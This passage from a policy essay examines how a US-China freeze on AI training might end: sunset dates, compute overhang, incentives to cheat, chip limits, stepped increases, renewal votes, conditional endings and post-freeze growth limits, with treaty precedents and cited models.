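A freeze on models would do nothing about this second gap. Suppose that when the halt begins, the leader could put 100 units of compute into one run and the trailing state 20. If both triple their compute each year, they will have 900 and 180 after two years, and the ratio will still be five to one. If the trailing state can only double its compute each year because it cannot buy the best chips, it will have 80, and the ratio will be more than eleven to one. In that case, the trailing state will be much further behind in compute when the halt ends, even though neither side's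 models have changed.

### The case that a date would reassure

A trailing state's view of a freeze would depend on what it expected to happen without one. If the Chinese government thought American companies would use their larger data centres to pull further ahead, it would expect to gain from almost any halt and would hardly need an end date. Trump seems to assume it thinks this. He said in September, "They want to stop our progress", when explaining why the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

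Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this would probably refuse a permanent freeze, which would keep it second for good, but it might accept a two-year one.

The Chinese government's comments after the September summit did not show which of these it believed. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes a foreign ministry statement that, as the technology develops, all parties can "strengthen exchanges, discuss in-depth and seek consensus". The statement shows a willingness to talk but makes no commitment on a halt, its length or the trade in chips.

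For countries with no leading AI company, access to advanced models would probably matter more than the date the freeze ends. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and Italy worried about access to civil nuclear technology. An AI freeze that left a few American and Chinese companies with the only advanced models would raise a similar fear of a technological monopoly. A right to use those models during the freeze would help these countries more than a promise that everyone could resume training in two years, since most countries could not afford to train their own.

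Both leading countries might also come to want a renewal. Gan's model assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the model, a 12-month mutual pause, with safety research continuing, lowers this to 27 percent. The 80 percent depends on one group's judgement, and many researchers would call it far too high. But if two years of research persuaded both governments that the danger was even a fraction of that size, they would have a shared reason to extend the limits, as the two superpowers did in 1977.

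### The case that a date would start a race

Critics of AI pauses worry about "overhang", meaning progress stored up while a restriction lasts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, describes how a five-year ban on all AI progress might create an overhang. Chips would keep improving during the ban. Once governments lifted it, developers could train with far more compute than before, and capabilities would grow extremely fast until they returned to their old trend.

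On this account, the world would end up roughly where it would have been without the ban, but it would go through several years of change in a much shorter time. People trying to test each new model or adapt to it would have less time before the next one.

Something like this has already begun without a treaty. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, partly because companies got better returns from refining smaller models. But the companies kept building data centres, so Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that growth in training compute could come back "with a vengeance".

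Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the argument to an agreement between the United States and China. It responds to *AI 2040: Plan A*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

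Forethought uses "dry tinder" to mean the compute and software that would pile up in those years. AI systems at that level could do AI research themselves, so one project working in secret might reach superintelligence "within a week". As the pause went on, more companies and countries would become able to try this, and each might be tempted to go first for fear of the others. Forethought expects that if the agreement collapsed, the race would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed it. It concedes that this is a small drawback to anyone who is very pessimistic about what would happen without the plan.

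Forethought is mainly worried about cheating and collapse, but a fixed expiry date would also give developers a lawful way to prepare to expand. Finke notes that developers who were confident the limits would lapse could spend the last part of the term reserving chips, writing the training code and testing it on small models, and an inspector would have nothing to object to. Finke adds that the date would give companies an obvious moment to lobby governments against renewal.

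### What the critics of overhang reply

Heninger asked whether any other technology had shown this pattern and answered "No". The discussion of the post includes a partial example, land speed records, though the faster growth did not last, and a possible one, the interwar US Navy. The Navy built quickly after the battleship holiday, but it had old ships to replace and a war to prepare for.

This is only mildly reassuring. Few technologies have been halted by agreement while factories kept making more and more of their main ingredient for other customers, so there are few cases where overhang could have appeared.

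A reply to *AI pause will likely backfire* accepts that a jump is more likely if governments pause and then remove every limit at once, but objects that nobody is advocating this. That is a fair description of the more detailed proposals, most of which would end on a condition or an official decision. But a plain two-year sunset clause would lift every limit on the same day unless negotiators added other terms, and they tend to choose the simplest text when they are short of time.

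AI Impacts asks whether a laboratory that resumes large training runs would return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been. That depends on what had limited its progress. If the limit was compute, a larger stock of chips would let it catch up quickly. If researchers mostly have to learn from one large model before they can design the next, they will have missed that experience during the halt, and extra chips will replace only part of it. Nobody has tested this with a halt as long as two years.

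### The leader's fear of being overtaken

The leading state would also have reason to fear the last months of a freeze. If both sides obey, the visible gap between their AI models does not change. But a trailing state that started cheating late would have more chips, so it would need less time to catch up. In Gan's model, where compute doubles every six months, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the freeze does, but less than six if it starts two years later.

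| Month in which secret work begins | Months needed to draw level | Months left in a two-year halt | Could the follower draw level before the restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 24 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 18 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 12 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 6 | No |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0 | No |

The table assumes that nobody detects the work. It shows a benefit of a fixed end date that critics of sunset clauses tend to overlook. A follower that started cheating in about the seventeenth month or later would not catch up before the leader was free to resume. Under an indefinite freeze, the leader would have to rely on inspectors alone for protection.

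Gan then asks when monitoring would be worth its cost. Each country pays for monitoring and gains from the agreement, and deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. With the values Gan chose, the agreement would be worth the cost of monitoring to both countries until almost the end of month 19.

On those figures, a two-year halt would just hold, because the approaching restart date would begin to protect the agreement before monitoring became too expensive. In a three-year halt, neither would be enough for about 13 months, from month 19 to month 32. Even the two-year halt has a thin margin. If the leader needed two months to restart after detecting a breach, monitoring would stop being worthwhile before month 11. If monitoring cost twice as much as Gan assumes, the agreement would not work at all.

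Gan invented the national payoffs to illustrate the argument, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken temporarily as a disaster in itself. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the halted leader but still loses the race to the most advanced AI, because the leader's research is much faster once it resumes. A government might accept the risk of being overtaken temporarily if it were calm, but probably not if it were frightened.

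In the model, the two sides' fears also conflict. A cap at the leader's level would reassure the trailing state by letting it catch up. But once the two were equal, any secret progress would immediately put whichever state cheated ahead. Gan finds that if a 12-month lead were decisive, two equal countries could sustain a pause for only about 12 months, compared with 19 in the main example. Freezing both states at their current levels would be more acceptable to the leader but would make the trailing state less willing to sign.

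### Limiting chips as well as training runs

Governments could reduce what builds up during the halt by limiting compute, its main ingredient. In Plan A, each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that advanced AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a good way to restrain it. *The scramble*, a 2026 post about preparing for a slowdown, lists as an open question whether governments also need to slow the accumulation of chips.

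Slower growth in computing power would leave less for everyone who uses AI, including hospitals, schools and software companies. If the world's computing power would otherwise have tripled each year, holding its growth to 1.5 times a year would leave a quarter as much after two years (2.25 times today's level instead of 9).

A common growth limit would also preserve the leader's advantage in hardware. Pakistan has blocked talks on fissile material for a similar reason, and China could fairly object to accepting a second freeze on top of the first. The parties could let the trailing state grow faster. If its hardware doubled each year while the leader's grew by half, after two years its 20 units would become 80 and the leader's 100 would become 225, reducing the ratio from five to one to less than three to one. The leader would have to agree to a smaller lead when the freeze ended.

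Supplies would need some protection from unrelated disputes. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths in response to American tariffs. A government that could cut off another's chips during a trade dispute could upset the balance of the freeze without breaking it.

The nearest precedent is New START's limit on launchers, which covered spares but not stored warheads. An agreement that covered chips but not algorithms would leave a similar gap. Still, limiting chips is probably the most useful of the remedies, because a large stock of unused compute would make all the others harder.

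### Lifting the limit in steps

Finke suggests raising the compute limit in steps, each ending one phase of the agreement. Developers would then prepare for several smaller increases, and governments could observe what happened after each.

The limit would have to rise in steps large enough to catch up with the computing power that companies kept adding during the halt. Suppose the limit triples on the day the halt ends and again every six months, which is faster than training compute has ever grown for long. If companies' computing power has grown fivefold a year and continues to, the limit will take four years to catch up with the largest possible training run. If it has grown by 1.5 times a year, the first step will be enough, because it allows a run three times larger and the largest possible run will have grown only 2.25 times during the halt.

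In the first case, a trailing state that signed up for two years would in practice be accepting six. It would also have to trust the other parties not to find a reason to delay each increase, although an automatic timetable would help.

The Iran deal's staggered dates are the closest precedent, but they did little to spread out the expected fall in breakout time. An AI timetable would work better if negotiators set the size of each step by its likely effect on capability, though that effect is difficult to estimate in advance.

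### Continuing unless a majority objects

The parties could agree that the freeze would renew automatically every two years unless a majority voted to end it. A deadlock would then keep the limits in place. Developers would be less sure that the freeze would end on schedule, so they would have less reason to prepare for that date.

Much would depend on who had a vote. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the 32 members of NATO. China would have one vote in 33, and a bloc led by its main rival could keep it restricted indefinitely. Germany was in a similar position under the Treaty of Versailles. If only the United States and China signed, a majority would require both, and the leading state could extend the freeze by refusing to end it. Either way, the trailing state would lose most of the reassurance that the end date was supposed to give.

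Each renewal would also give computing power more time to build up. If the stock tripled every year, a four-year freeze would allow a training run 81 times larger than before, compared with 9 times after two years. Governments might see more risk in letting the freeze expire each time it came up for renewal, and a temporary freeze could become permanent without anyone choosing that.

In 1995 Indonesia proposed this rule for the NPT, with 25-year periods, but the parties never adopted it. Most of the states it would have bound wanted the restriction to last anyway. The rule suits an agreement with many members who broadly support it, and there is little reason to expect two rivals to support a freeze in the same way.

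### Ending on a condition

A fixed end date does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Finke rates a time limit "low" for accuracy, meaning how well it tracks the real risk, and "high" for how easily the parties can verify it. Finke rates progress in preparing for advanced AI "high" for accuracy but only "medium" for verification.

Governments could require a capable model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful output before they lifted the limits, but the result would depend heavily on who did the testing and for how long. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which developers paid people to try this on an AI system for a fixed time. No single tester succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

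Companies would try hard to meet the letter of any condition for ending the freeze, and a party that wanted the freeze to continue would try to keep the condition from being met. Finke gives the example of a rule that lifts the limits after a period without serious AI incidents, which someone could defeat by causing one. An expert council could use its judgement, but governments would then be giving up a decision that each would want to make itself.

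There is little precedent for tying a treaty's end to conditions. Finke examined agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the NPT, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The Iran deal used a condition for one part, the European sanctions, which were to end when the condition was met or on a set date, whichever came first.

An AI freeze could copy that clause. The trailing state would know the longest it might have to wait, but everyone would be accepting the risk that the limits would end before AI was safe. If the clause said "whichever comes later" instead, the limits would last at least until AI was safe, but the trailing state would not know how long it might have to wait.

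Finke recommends combining several of these ideas in a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. This would give governments time to learn what to ask for. But each party would know from the start that it could probably end the limits by rejecting every proposal, so the plan depends on both rivals still wanting limits in year five.

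### A speed limit after the end

The parties could instead let training resume on the promised date but limit how fast it grows from then on. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows why this would leave room for safety work. If compute quadruples in a year, a laboratory that would have used half its compute for capabilities research can start a year late and follow the same path using only one-eighth. After a two-year delay, it would need only about 3 percent. The overhang would still exist, but the laboratory could use it for safety research or to serve customers.

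In Gan's scenario, a laboratory under such a rule first puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats the old path. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan stresses nobody has measured. Gan's paper also cites Koh and Sanguanmoo, who find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case when regulators are still learning how dangerous a technology is.

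A speed limit would remove much of the reward for being ready on the day the freeze ends, because a developer with 25 times the compute could not use it all at once. But the unused compute would be a constant temptation to break the limit. If the limit rose only as fast as the chip stock, the amount of unused compute would never shrink, and a government that broke the rule could move ahead within months. Inspectors would therefore have to stay long after the freeze officially ended.

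The trailing state would also object if both sides had to grow at the same rate, because it would stay behind and gain very little from the end of the freeze it had waited for. Limiting only the leader, or letting those behind grow faster, would answer this objection but lose the leader's consent.

The nearest precedent is the "reasonable pace" of growth in the Iran deal, which the parties had no agreed way to measure. An AI agreement would need a numerical limit, such as a maximum training run size for each year. Negotiators would have to set it before the freeze began, when the trailing state could still refuse to sign.
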